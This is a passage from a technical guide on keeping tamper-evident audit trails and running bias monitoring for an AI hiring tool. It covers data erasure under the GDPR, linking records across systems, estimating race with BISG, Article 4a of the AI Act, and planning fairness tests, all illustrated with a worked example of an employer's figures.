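A chain also cannot reveal an event that was never added to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses it leaves no trace. If the example tool failed to log 100 of April's rejected women, the other 900 records would still form a valid chain.

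The employer can reduce this risk by having the careers website number each application before the tool sees it. An application that the tool skips then leaves a gap in the numbers. To detect false entries, the employer needs evidence from another system, such as the document server's log of who opened which file. An attacker who takes over the whole computer can write convincing false records from then on, and the anchors protect only the earlier records.

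### Keeping evidence while erasing personal data

An audit trail that nobody can alter can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and lets people ask for erasure sooner. Organisations may keep records that the law obliges them to keep or that they need for legal claims, but these exceptions don't justify keeping everything indefinitely. Using pseudonyms doesn't remove the conflict, because the employer can still link each pseudonym to a person.

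The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The employer stores the application and the decision details in a separate database and puts only a hash of them in the chain. It can later delete the details, and the chain will still pass its checks.

However, as Beshane notes, hashing does not make a field confidential if it has few possible values. Anyone who finds the hash of a field for sex can hash "male" and "female" and see which one matches. The employer should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, store that number with the personal data, and delete both together.

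Copies in backups and write-once storage are harder to delete. The employer can encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted, which leaves the copies unreadable. This works only if the key can't be recreated from another key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted one. Destroying the batch key would make every other record in the batch unreadable unless the employer re-encrypted those records first. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR, since that depends partly on whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

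Erasure also affects bias monitoring. Suppose ten women whom version 2 rejected in April have their data erased. An auditor who recalculates the month's results from the remaining records will find that 60 of 390 women advanced and that the impact ratio was 0.77, not the 0.75 the employer reported. The employer should therefore save the month's counts before it deletes anything. It should also log each deletion with its date, the legal ground, and the month, group and result it affects, but no name or pseudonym. With ten such entries, the auditor can account for the difference. In a very small group, even this entry might identify someone, so the employer may have to combine groups or months.

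The employer should set a deletion date for each kind of record in advance, based on the legal minimum retention period, and lock the records in write-once storage until that date. A longer lock would force the employer to keep data it should have deleted, and a shorter one would leave records unprotected when an auditor may still need them. The employer also needs a way to suspend deletion when an applicant complains.

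## Connecting records held in different systems

The example employer's five kinds of record would normally be kept in different places. The careers website holds the applications, the provider's servers hold the scores, and the compliance department keeps the group data and test results. Some approvals may exist only in someone's email. Even if each record is accurate and tamper-evident, an auditor may be unable to work out how version 2 treated women, because nothing links a score to the applicant's sex or to the version that produced it.

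### A half-year report that pools two versions

Suppose the example employer's compliance department reports on January to June as one period, using decision records that have no version field. Like a yearly audit that pools the versions, it finds an impact ratio of 0.85, which is above four-fifths, so it looks no further. If it joined the same decisions to the change record, which dates the switch to version 2 to 1 April, it would get a different picture:

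| Decisions counted | Men advanced | Women advanced | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, January to March | 300 of 1,500 | 228 of 1,200 | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
| Version 2, April to June | 300 of 1,500 | 180 of 1,200 | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Both versions | 600 of 3,000 | 408 of 2,400 | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |

Because the men's rate is the same under both versions, the pooled ratio *R* is a weighted average of the two separate ratios:

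*R* = *w* × 0.95 + (1 − *w*) × 0.75

Here *w* is the share of women's applications that version 1 handled. For January to June it is one half, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.85. If version 2 had gone live on 1 June, *w* would be five-sixths and the pooled ratio would be 0.92. Pooling therefore hides a problem most when the problem is recent. The pooled ratio drops below 0.8 only when version 2 has handled more than three-quarters of the women's applications.

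In this case the employer could also find the fall by comparing March with April, because the switch came at the start of a month. That would not work if the two versions had run side by side from January to June, each screening half the applicants. Every month, version 1 would have advanced 38 of 200 women and version 2 would have advanced 30 of 200. The monthly ratio would have stayed at 0.85, and nobody could have found the difference between the versions without a version field.

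### Identifiers, clocks, emails and dashboards

Other broken links are easier to spot. The careers website may identify an applicant by email address and the recruiters' system by name and date of birth, so someone has to match the records by name. Suppose this works for all the men but fails for 40 of the 340 women the tool rejected in April, because they registered under a different surname. It works for all the women who advanced, because recruiters correct the details of people they invite to interview. The matched data then show 60 of 360 women advancing instead of 60 of 400, which raises the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.83. The unmatched records are a warning sign, so a report that depends on matching should give their number separately for advanced and rejected applicants.

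When systems' clocks differ, their combined records can show events in an impossible order. The tool rejected a woman at 14:32 on 10 June, and a recruiter agreed at 15:10. If the clock in the recruiters' system were an hour slow, the review would appear to come 22 minutes before the score, and an auditor might suspect that the recruiter had made up the review. Time zones cause similar errors. Version 2 went live at 00:05 UTC on 1 April, which was 20:05 on 31 March in New York. If a system there kept local time, a report that assigned versions by month would attribute decisions made later that evening to version 1.

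If an approval is recorded only in email, the audit trail shows a release with no prior approval. The waiver of 30 March, for example, might be only an email that says "fine to go ahead with the new model", with no version number and no mention of the check due by 5 May. The employer may also delete the mailbox when its owner leaves. An employer that finds such a message later should add it to the trail with both the date it was sent and the date it was added.

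Many dashboards recalculate their figures from current data whenever someone opens them. Suppose that on 5 May the dashboard shows a ratio of 0.75 for April, and the compliance officer raises an alert. In June, ten women whom the tool rejected in April ask for a review, and recruiters advance them. The dashboard now shows that 70 of April's 400 women advanced, with a ratio of 0.88, so the alert looks like a mistake. An auditor will notice that nobody can reproduce the figure the officer signed off. The employer can avoid this by saving each monthly result as a separate entry and using the dashboard only for display.

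### Who counts as an applicant

Two systems can also disagree because they count different people as applicants. Under American guidance from 1979, quoted in FindLaw's *Defining an “Applicant” in the High Tech World* (2004), an applicant is someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job, and the precise definition depends on the employer's own procedures. The EEOC and three other agencies proposed a definition for online applicants in 2004 but withdrew it in 2008. Employers therefore have some freedom in defining the term, and the designers of each system may have defined it differently.

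Suppose three systems give these counts for April, when 100 men and 60 women advanced:

| System | Who counts as an applicant | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers website | Anyone who starts the form | 520 | 480 | 0.65 |
| Screening tool | Anyone who submits the form | 500 | 400 | 0.75 |
| Recruiters' system | Anyone who meets the minimum requirements | 450 | 300 | 0.90 |

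The arithmetic is right in every row. The employer should choose one definition in its policy and save it with each result. If the tool itself decides who meets the minimum requirements, the last definition is a poor choice because it leaves some of the tool's rejections out of the count.

### Systems missing from the inventory

An auditor can't request the records of a system that nobody listed. In April 2025, New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of four state agencies' use of AI between January 2019 and November 2024. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that the state had no inventory of the AI its agencies used, and that none of the four had periodically checked its systems for accuracy and bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the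 state's technology office had determined that the software counted as AI. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that the Office for the Aging was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device it gave to older people.

The state published its first inventory that December. It lists 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but left out facial recognition, which it has used since 2010. The State Police do not appear, although state contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor that another agency listed.

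A gap could have several causes. The inventory covers AI that directly affects the public, which agencies can interpret differently, and it excludes internal tools. Agencies may also ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety. The state has not disclosed how many agencies submitted anything or how many entries it withheld, so an outsider cannot tell an undeclared tool from a confidential one.

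New York City's list is better because readers can tell agencies that reported no tools from those that did not answer. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) names all 58 agencies that took part for 2025, including 39 that reported no tools. The other 19 reported 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier.

However, agencies certify their own submissions. The city's technology office had no way to verify all of them independently, according to *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), citymeetings.nyc's summary of an October 2024 council hearing. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's August 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit found the city still had no complete inventory. Smart Cities Dive adds that people in city government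 still disagreed about the definition of AI, and that the technology office had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

A private employer has fewer systems to list than a state government, but its staff can also disagree about what counts as an AI system. A recruiter who turns on a ranking feature in software the company already owns may not think of the feature as a new AI system.

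### Listing systems and linking their records

Repairs should start with the inventory, because the later steps depend on knowing which systems exist. The example employer could list every system that handles an application between its arrival and the final decision, and only then work out which ones use AI, instead of asking departments whether they use it. It should check the list against its payments to software suppliers, since contract records exposed the gap for the State Police.

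Each entry needs to list the versions in use and their dates. New York City's entries show whether an agency updated a tool during the year and, if so, how. The entry for a model that helps select child-protection cases for review shows that the agency retrained it, but doesn't include a version number or the date of the change. An outsider with the model's results for the year could not tell which came before the retraining and which came after.

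Next, the employer should give each record an owner, who answers for its completeness and knows when the company may delete it. The example employer's list might look like this:

| System | Records | Owner | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers website | Applications received | Recruitment operations manager | Application number, pseudonym |
| Screening tool, on the provider's servers | Scores and results | Head of recruitment | Application number, version |
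| Recruiters' system | Human reviews | Head of recruitment | Application number |
| Release register | Changes, approvals and waivers | IT manager | Version |
| Group database | Sex, race and other characteristics | Compliance officer | Pseudonym |
| Monitoring file | Test results, alerts and responses | Head of compliance | Month, version |

The identifiers in the last column replace names for matching records. Later systems copy the application number from the careers website. A person who applies twice has two application numbers but one pseudonym, so the employer can count either applications or people. The tool copies the version identifier from the release register into the record of each decision. None of these identifiers has to reveal who the applicant is. In New York City's child-protection model, the case number is the only identifier left.

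The systems also need a common vocabulary for events. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) proposes six types: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each event links to the earlier events it depended on, so a reviewer can work backwards from a conclusion. For the rejection of 10 June, the application file is a source, the score of 61 is an inference, the rejection is a decision and the recruiter's agreement is an attestation. In the monthly report, the decision records are the source, the counting is a transformation and the finding of 0.75 is a decision.

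Following the links between records is fast. In Nakrani's test, software traced the last event in a chain of 100,000 back to the first in about a tenth of a second. People still have to agree on what terms such as "decision" mean. If one system records a decision when the tool rejects someone, and another only when a recruiter confirms the rejection, their totals will differ.

### Reconciling the counts every month

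Even with shared identifiers, records go missing. Reconciliation means comparing what two systems hold about the same events and explaining any difference. For May, the example employer would look in the tool's log for each of the 1,000 application numbers from the careers website. Suppose it finds 988 with a decision in May, nine that the tool screened on 1 June, and three with no decision.

The employer should record the three cases as unexplained and calculate how much they could change the impact ratio. If all three were women the tool rejected, leaving them out would raise the ratio from 0.750 to 0.756. That difference has almost no effect on the bias test, but the three people may still be waiting for an answer.

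Comparing totals alone is quicker but less reliable. A log with ten missing decisions and ten duplicates also adds up to 1,000.

The same monthly check can cover other links:

- Every decision has a version that was live at that time, according to the release register.
- Every release has an earlier approval.
- Every applicant has an entry in the group database, even if it reads "not stated".
- Every alert has a response.

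Someone outside the team that runs the tool should do this work and save the outcome, including the months when everything matched.

### Contract terms and signed references

The employer needs access to the provider's log to reconcile it. New York's prison system had this problem with AI that monitors prisoners' phone calls. Government Technology reports that the prison system's contract with the vendor did not address reducing bias. The vendor claimed to have mitigated bias, but the Comptroller's auditors could not verify that this had worked, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). Inventories may not reveal such gaps in advance. New York City's rules do not explicitly require reporting of contract terms or subcontractors, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

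An employer has most influence over a provider before it signs. It should ask for:

- a monthly file of decisions with the application number, version, score, threshold and result
- notice of each new version before release, with the provider's test results
- retention of the logs for as long as the employer's longest legal duty, even if the contract ends sooner
- access for the employer's auditor, and the same terms for any subcontractor

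A small employer may not get all of this from a large provider, but it can still save every score it receives, along with the time and any version identifier, and count the results itself.

Some material, such as training data or another customer's results, will stay with the provider whatever the contract says. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers, in which the provider gives the employer a digitally signed reference to a record in its own store, along with harmless details such as the model version and the hash of a file. Suppose the provider tested version 2 on confidential data and sent such a reference before the release. If a regulator later obtained the test report, it could check it against the hash. The employer would know that a report existed, but not whether the test was any good. The provider could also delete the report, so the contract should set a retention period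 for any record a pointer refers to.

### One central store or linked local stores

The employer can copy all its events into one central store, or leave each record in the system that created it and rely on the links between records. With a central store, an auditor can reconstruct April's events with one query, and one team can apply one retention schedule. The store can also timestamp each event on arrival, which helps expose a system whose clock is wrong. But if scores, sex and race are all in one place, a single breach or dishonest administrator can do more harm.

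Local stores keep sensitive data with the people who need it, and they are often the only option when the records belong to different companies. However, a link breaks when either side deletes its record. If the provider keeps logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, a reference to a score from January will point to a deleted record by August. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest a shared ledger run by a neutral party, to which several organisations send events. That could suit a provider with hundreds of customers, but they would all have to trust the operator, and someone would have to pay for the ledger.

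For an employer with 12,000 decisions a year, combining central and separate storage makes most sense. The central store would hold decisions under pseudonyms, along with versions, approvals and monthly results. Application files and group data would stay in their own systems. Once a month, the compliance department would link applicants' sex to the decisions, count the results for each version and save only the counts centrally.

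## Obtaining data on sex, race and other protected characteristics

To compare groups, the example employer has to know who belongs to them. It needs this information even if sex and ethnicity are removed from the tool's inputs, because other details can stand in for them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a public body that looks for student-grant fraud using the type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of these reveals a student's ethnicity by itself, but a combination of them might. The public body can check whether it does only by comparing these details with the students' actual ethnicity.

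### Four sources of group data

The simplest source is a voluntary question. The employer asks applicants their sex on the careers website, and in April 900 of 1,000 answered. It should record the response rate separately for people who advanced and people it rejected, because a large difference would suggest that the missing answers were distorting the selection rates. In April, 160 of the 178 who advanced and 740 of the 822 it rejected had answered, which is 90% of each group. A form that offers only "male" and "female" may get more blanks than one with further options.

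Using existing records, such as payroll files or government registers, avoids having to ask applicants, but these records often arrive late or cover the wrong people. An employer that fills gaps from payroll files learns the sex of the people it hired but not of those it rejected. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that delays in recording patients' race changed the measured health gaps between groups, and that estimating the missing entries did not reliably correct this.

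Organisations can also estimate race from names and addresses, or submit test applications with invented identities. For example, the employer could run 500 applications through a copy of the tool twice, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's. If the scores change, the name affects them. Even if the scores stay the same, the tool may still disadvantage women through something the test didn't vary, such as career breaks. Test applications need no personal data about real applicants, but they can't replace monthly selection rates.

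| Source | Main weakness | What the trail should record |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Some people don't answer | Exact question and options, date asked, response rates among advanced and rejected applicants |
| Existing records | Gaps, late entries and outdated categories | Origin and date of the data, definitions, share of applicants matched |
| Estimation from name and address | Errors that differ between groups | Method and version, name list, size of area, way of turning probabilities into counts, error rate for each group |
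| Test applications | No evidence about real applicants' results | Applications and identities used, tool version, number of pairs, difference in results with its margin of error |

### How BISG estimates race

The usual way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Lenders have a particular need for it. Regulation B generally bars them from collecting an applicant's race except for mortgages, where federal law requires it, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether estimates could support penalties. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers also provide for the use of estimated race.

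BISG combines two facts about a person, the surname *s* and the area *g* where they live, to calculate the probability that they belong to racial group *r*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = [P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)] ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, taken from the US Census. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all people in group *r* who live in area *g*. The sum runs over every group *r′*, so a person's probabilities add up to 1.

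Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and that the applicant's area is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 10 = 3 for Black and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 3 ÷ (3 + 1.4), or 68%. The employer can then count this person as Black, or as 0.68 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one. The two methods can give different selection rates, so the employer should choose one in advance.

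The formula is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out that the Census counts Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans together as Asian, though they often have different surnames and live in different places. The Census figures also describe the general population, but the people who apply for a payroll job may differ from their neighbours.

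### How accurate the estimates are

Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked a version of the method that also uses first names, known as BIFSG, against the race that voters had reported in six southern states. The records cover more than 38 million people. The table gives the share whose race the method identified correctly:

| Group | Women | Men |
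|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Marriage explains much of the accuracy gap between Asian women and men, and between Hispanic women and men. Many women take their husband's surname, so the method can misclassify them if he is of another race. In North Carolina, Dasanaike looked up the earlier surnames of women who had changed their surname and shared the new one with a man of another race they lived with. Using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women in this group and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. An employer that estimates race this way should be wary of its results for Asian and Hispanic women, even if the method's overall accuracy looks high.

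Rare surnames cause another problem because the Census list covers only names that at least 100 people share, which leaves out about 10% of the population. For these people, standard BISG relies on the address alone. Dasanaike and Imai found that in North Carolina and Florida the list omits the surnames of 16 to 18% of Asian voters but only 6 to 11% of white voters. They reduced the errors by training software to estimate race from the spelling of unlisted names.

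Even random errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 20% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a quarter of the people the method labels Black are white, and 5% of those it labels white are Black, the employer will measure rates of about 16.3% for Black applicants and 19.8% for white applicants. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Xin and colleagues show that regression analyses blend the groups in the same way.

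Real errors aren't random, so they can also exaggerate a gap. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes another estimation model, notes that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of wealthy areas as white. If a hiring tool favours applicants from those areas, successful Black applicants will be more likely than unsuccessful ones to be counted as white. The paper also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

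An employer can check its method of estimating race by comparing the estimates with the race its applicants reported, though applicants who didn't answer the question may differ. It should repeat the check whenever the method changes. In April 2026, the Census Bureau released new surname figures and its first usable list of first names. An employer that adopted them mid-year might see its impact ratios change even though its hiring tool hadn't. To separate the effect of the new method from that of the tool, it should calculate at least one month's ratios with both methods and save both results.

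### What 100 unstated answers can do to April's result

BISG doesn't estimate sex, so it can't help with the 100 applicants in April who didn't state theirs. Version 2 advanced 18 of them and rejected 82. If every one of them is either a man or a woman, the employer can calculate the lowest and highest possible results:

| Assumption about the 100 | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
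|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100 of 500 | 60 of 400 | 0.75 |
| The 18 advanced are men, the 82 rejected are women | 118 of 518 | 60 of 482 | 0.55 |
| The 18 advanced are women, the 82 rejected are men | 100 of 582 | 78 of 418 | 1.09 |
| 60 men and 40 women, advanced at the same rates as the others | 112 of 560 | 66 of 440 | 0.75 |

Missing answers from a tenth of the applicants therefore leave open whether the tool favoured men or women. The extremes are very unlikely, since they require the tool to have advanced everyone of one sex in this group and nobody of the other. The last row is more plausible because it accounts for exactly 18 successful applicants without assuming anything unusual, though it doesn't prove that the group was made up this way.

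Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated similar bounds for New York's published bias audits, most of which lacked data on some applicants. Let *x* be the number of people whose group is unknown, *n* the number of known applicants from one group and *k* the number of those who advanced. If all the unknown people belonged to that group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

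*k* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

For women in April, the limits are 60 ÷ 500 and 160 ÷ 500, or 12% and 32%. Gerchick and colleagues divide by the rate of the most-selected group, here the men's 20%, which gives ratios from 0.60 to 1.60. Their formula doesn't use the outcomes of the 100 unknown applicants, so it allows for all of them to have advanced. The example employer knows that only 18 did, which lowers the upper limit to 1.09. The lower limit is 0.55 instead of 0.60 because the employer's calculation also includes the possibility that the unknown applicants raise the men's rate.

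The trail should therefore include the size of the unknown group, how many of its members advanced, and both bounds next to the main result. An auditor can then account for all 1,000 applications and see how far the conclusion depends on people who didn't answer. But the employer shouldn't use the upper bound to dismiss an alert, because the best estimate is still 0.75 and the true figure could just as well be lower. A better response is to ask all 100 people again, including the 82 the employer rejected, and record how many reply.

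### Small and intersecting groups

A tool may treat women and Asian applicants well on average but not Asian women. To check, the employer needs to know both the sex and race of each applicant, so it can't include anyone who leaves out either one. If 90% of applicants state their sex and 90% state their race, and the two choices are unrelated, the employer has both for only 81%.

Suppose 20 of April's 400 women are Asian and three of them advance, a rate of 15%. One more success would raise the rate to 20%. If the 100 applicants of unstated sex didn't state their race either, the rate for Asian women could be anywhere from 3% to 55%. Estimating race wouldn't help much, since at the accuracy Dasanaike measured, the method would correctly identify only about 11 of the 20.

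The employer can combine several months of data from the same version. April to June would give it about 60 Asian women. It should fix the combinations in advance, as with the choice of measure. New York's rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that this often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results. An internal trail should keep the counts for such groups even when they are too small for a firm conclusion, since the counts may become large enough over several years. Published reports may need to merge small groups to protect privacy.

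### Article 4a and the GDPR

The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The example employer's monthly comparison of men and women therefore needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, while a comparison by ethnicity needs an exception to the ban. Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. An applicant may feel unable to refuse a possible employer.

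Article 4a of the AI Act provides another exception. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Previously, only those providers had this permission. A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers can also cause bias, so the permission now covers them, as well as the providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to the recital, providers can also use Article 4a to prepare before the high-risk duties start. The article permits deployers to do this work but does not require it.

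The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets six conditions, and the employer needs evidence for each:

| Condition | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | A dated note on the alternatives considered and why they fall short |
| Technical limits on reuse, and up-to-date security, including pseudonyms | Database settings and security tests |
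| Access only for authorised people, with documentation | An access log and confidentiality agreements |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | A log of exports, and contracts with suppliers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Deletion records |
| Reasons for strict necessity in the GDPR's records of processing | The entry itself |

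The word "strictly" was disputed. The European Commission's proposal required only that the processing be necessary. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for the stricter test in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the final law includes it. The two bodies also stressed that all the GDPR's conditions still apply and that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing. An employer may therefore have to justify the same database both to a data protection authority that thinks it holds too much data and to a market surveillance authority that wants proof of monitoring.

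Two of the conditions make an audit harder. If the employer corrects a bias in July, it may have to delete April's ethnicity data at that point, so an auditor who arrives in January couldn't recalculate the result. Before deleting the data, the employer could save the counts and ask an internal auditor to check them. The ban on access by other parties is harder to work around, because an outside auditor may count as another party and the article has no exception for auditors. Joint guidelines from the Commission and the Board are due to cover bias detection, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that the final version could appear by the end of 2026.

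### Keeping group data from the people who decide

American employers commonly ask about sex and race on a voluntary form and store the answers apart from the application to keep them from recruiters. This protects applicants from a biased recruiter, and it also protects the employer if a rejected applicant claims that a recruiter held her race against her. The access log can show whether the recruiter ever opened the stored answers, but it is only partial evidence, because a recruiter may infer race from a name or sex from a photograph.

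Digital rights groups object to collecting the data at all. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a coalition that includes Amnesty International warns that Article 4a makes it normal to put sensitive data into AI systems. The coalition also argues that pseudonyms are weak protection because advanced AI tools can be used to identify the people behind them. A database of applicants' religion or sexual orientation could do serious harm if someone leaked it or used it for another purpose.

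The risk is real, but an employer with no ethnicity data can't find out whether its tool rejects people because of details linked to ethnicity. The case for collecting the data is strongest for tools that decide who gets a job or a loan, and much weaker for minor AI tools. Employers can limit the harm in several ways, but each makes the auditor's work harder.

The employer can store the group database separately from the decisions and join the two only for the monthly count. This takes little effort, and an auditor with access to both stores can still recalculate everything. But the employer can rejoin the data at any time, so the auditor also has to check the access log.

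A trusted third party, such as a research institute, can collect the answers directly from applicants. The employer sends it a list of pseudonyms and results, and gets back only totals. Recruiters then have no database to misuse, but the auditor has to examine a second organisation and rely on it to keep its records. For ethnicity data in the EU, the employer would also need legal advice on whether this arrangement breaks the ban on access by other parties.

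**Encrypted computation.** Two organisations can calculate a total without either learning anyone's answer. In one simple method, the applicant's browser turns "woman" into 1 and "man" into 0, then splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. A 1 might become 7,342 and −7,341. Each organisation receives one part. To count the women who advanced in April, each adds up its parts for the 160 successful applicants who stated their sex. Adding the two sums gives the number of women, 60. If 40 women were missing from the count, for instance, the auditor couldn't open individual records to find out why. The auditor therefore has to test the software on invented data with a known total. Both organisations must also keep their parts for as long as anyone may need to repeat the count.

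For 1,000 applicants a month, separate data stores are probably enough. If the auditor isn't allowed to see ethnicity data, they can write a query that returns only counts and watch the compliance officer run it. This is weaker evidence than direct access, because the auditor can't check individual entries, but it is much better than accepting the employer's own report.

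## Running the bias tests and recording their results

Once the example employer can link each decision to an applicant's sex, software can calculate a month's impact ratio in seconds. Interpreting the ratio takes more care because it varies by chance. An employer that tests often enough will eventually see a low ratio even if its tool treats men and women alike. The employer therefore has to set its measure, limits and testing schedule in advance.

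### The monitoring plan

A monitoring plan is a dated document that specifies what the employer will measure, how often, and which results will count as a warning. The example employer might approve this one in December, before the year it covers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men every month; race, and combinations of sex and race, every quarter |
| Measure | Women's selection rate divided by men's at the first screening, separately for each version |
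| Schedule | Sign-off by the fifth of the following month |
| Minimum sample | 300 applicants in each group; if a month has fewer, combine it with the next |
| Limits for an alert | A ratio below 0.8 in one month, or a running test that reaches 20 |
| Unstated sex | Leave out of the main figure and report the bounds |
| Who receives an alert | Compliance officer the same day; heads of compliance and recruitment within two working days |
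| Changes to the plan | New dated text with reasons; keep the old one |

The plan separates versions because the half-year figure that pools them looks acceptable. If the provider's bias profile uses a different measure, the employer can add that measure to the plan.

Researchers who want to prove that they didn't tailor a test to its results register the design first. For *Which Loans, Not How Many*, a study of models that predict when homeowners will repay their mortgages early, Xu (2026) registered the test periods, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading the loan data. The employer can show that its plan also came first by sending the plan's hash to its outside auditor before January.

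It can also write the limits as code, which leaves less room for argument about what the plan meant. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe a tool that reads a stream of decisions and issues a warning as soon as a condition is true. One such condition is that the selection rates of two groups differ by more than a tolerance ε:

|P(advanced | woman) − P(advanced | man)| > ε

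After only a few decisions, this condition could be true by chance, so the tool lets users blend early figures with a prior estimate until they have more data.

A test of FairMon on content moderation at the Google Play Store also shows why the schedule matters. In December 2025 the share of automatic decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden.

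### Selection rates now, error rates later

The employer can compare selection rates as soon as the tool has made its decisions. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that the comparison requires only the model's predictions for all applicants and their demographic details.

An employer can calculate error rates, such as the true positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the tool advances), only once it knows what happened after the tool's decisions. Baumeister and colleagues compare true positive rates between groups for COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their monitor can't use an assessment until two years later, when the data show whether the person reoffended.

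Even after a long wait, testers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks never observe repayment by people they refuse, and that tests on approved applicants have misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a disparity calculated among accepted people leaves out those who were rejected.

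The employer should label any error rate it reports as covering advanced applicants only, because it cannot see whether the applicants it rejected would have passed an interview. Suppose that 70 of the 100 men and 48 of the 60 women whom version 2 advanced in April pass the interview. If 20 of the 400 rejected men and 34 of the 340 rejected women would also have passed, the tool found 78% of the qualified men but only 59% of the qualified women. If only three of the rejected women would have passed, it found 94% of the qualified women. The employer's data are the same in both cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cautions that the documentation the law requires may leave out these unseen outcomes.

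An employer can learn about rejected applicants by interviewing a few of them at random. If it interviewed 20 rejected men and 20 rejected women every month, it would have interviewed 240 of each after a year. If 24 of the women passed, it could estimate that between 6% and 14% of all the women it rejected would have passed. This would take 480 extra interviews a year, which a large employer might accept and a small one probably wouldn't.

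While waiting for outcomes, an employer can track proxy indicators, such as changes in the scores or in the applicants' characteristics. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection data set, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected every simulated shift in the mix of transactions but missed cases where transactions looked the same but their link to fraud had changed. By analogy, a hiring tool's indicators might show that different people were applying, but not that a certificate had stopped predicting good work.

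The employer also has to decide which outcome to wait for. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that only checked how well the algorithm predicted costs could have missed this disparity. If an employer counts a good appraisal from a manager as success, its plan should record who chose that measure and why.

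### Testing April's figures

In April, version 2 advanced 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women, so the ratio was 0.75. To judge whether chance could easily produce such a gap, the compliance officer can use a standard test for two proportions:

1. Combine the groups. The tool advanced 160 of 900 people, or 17.8%.
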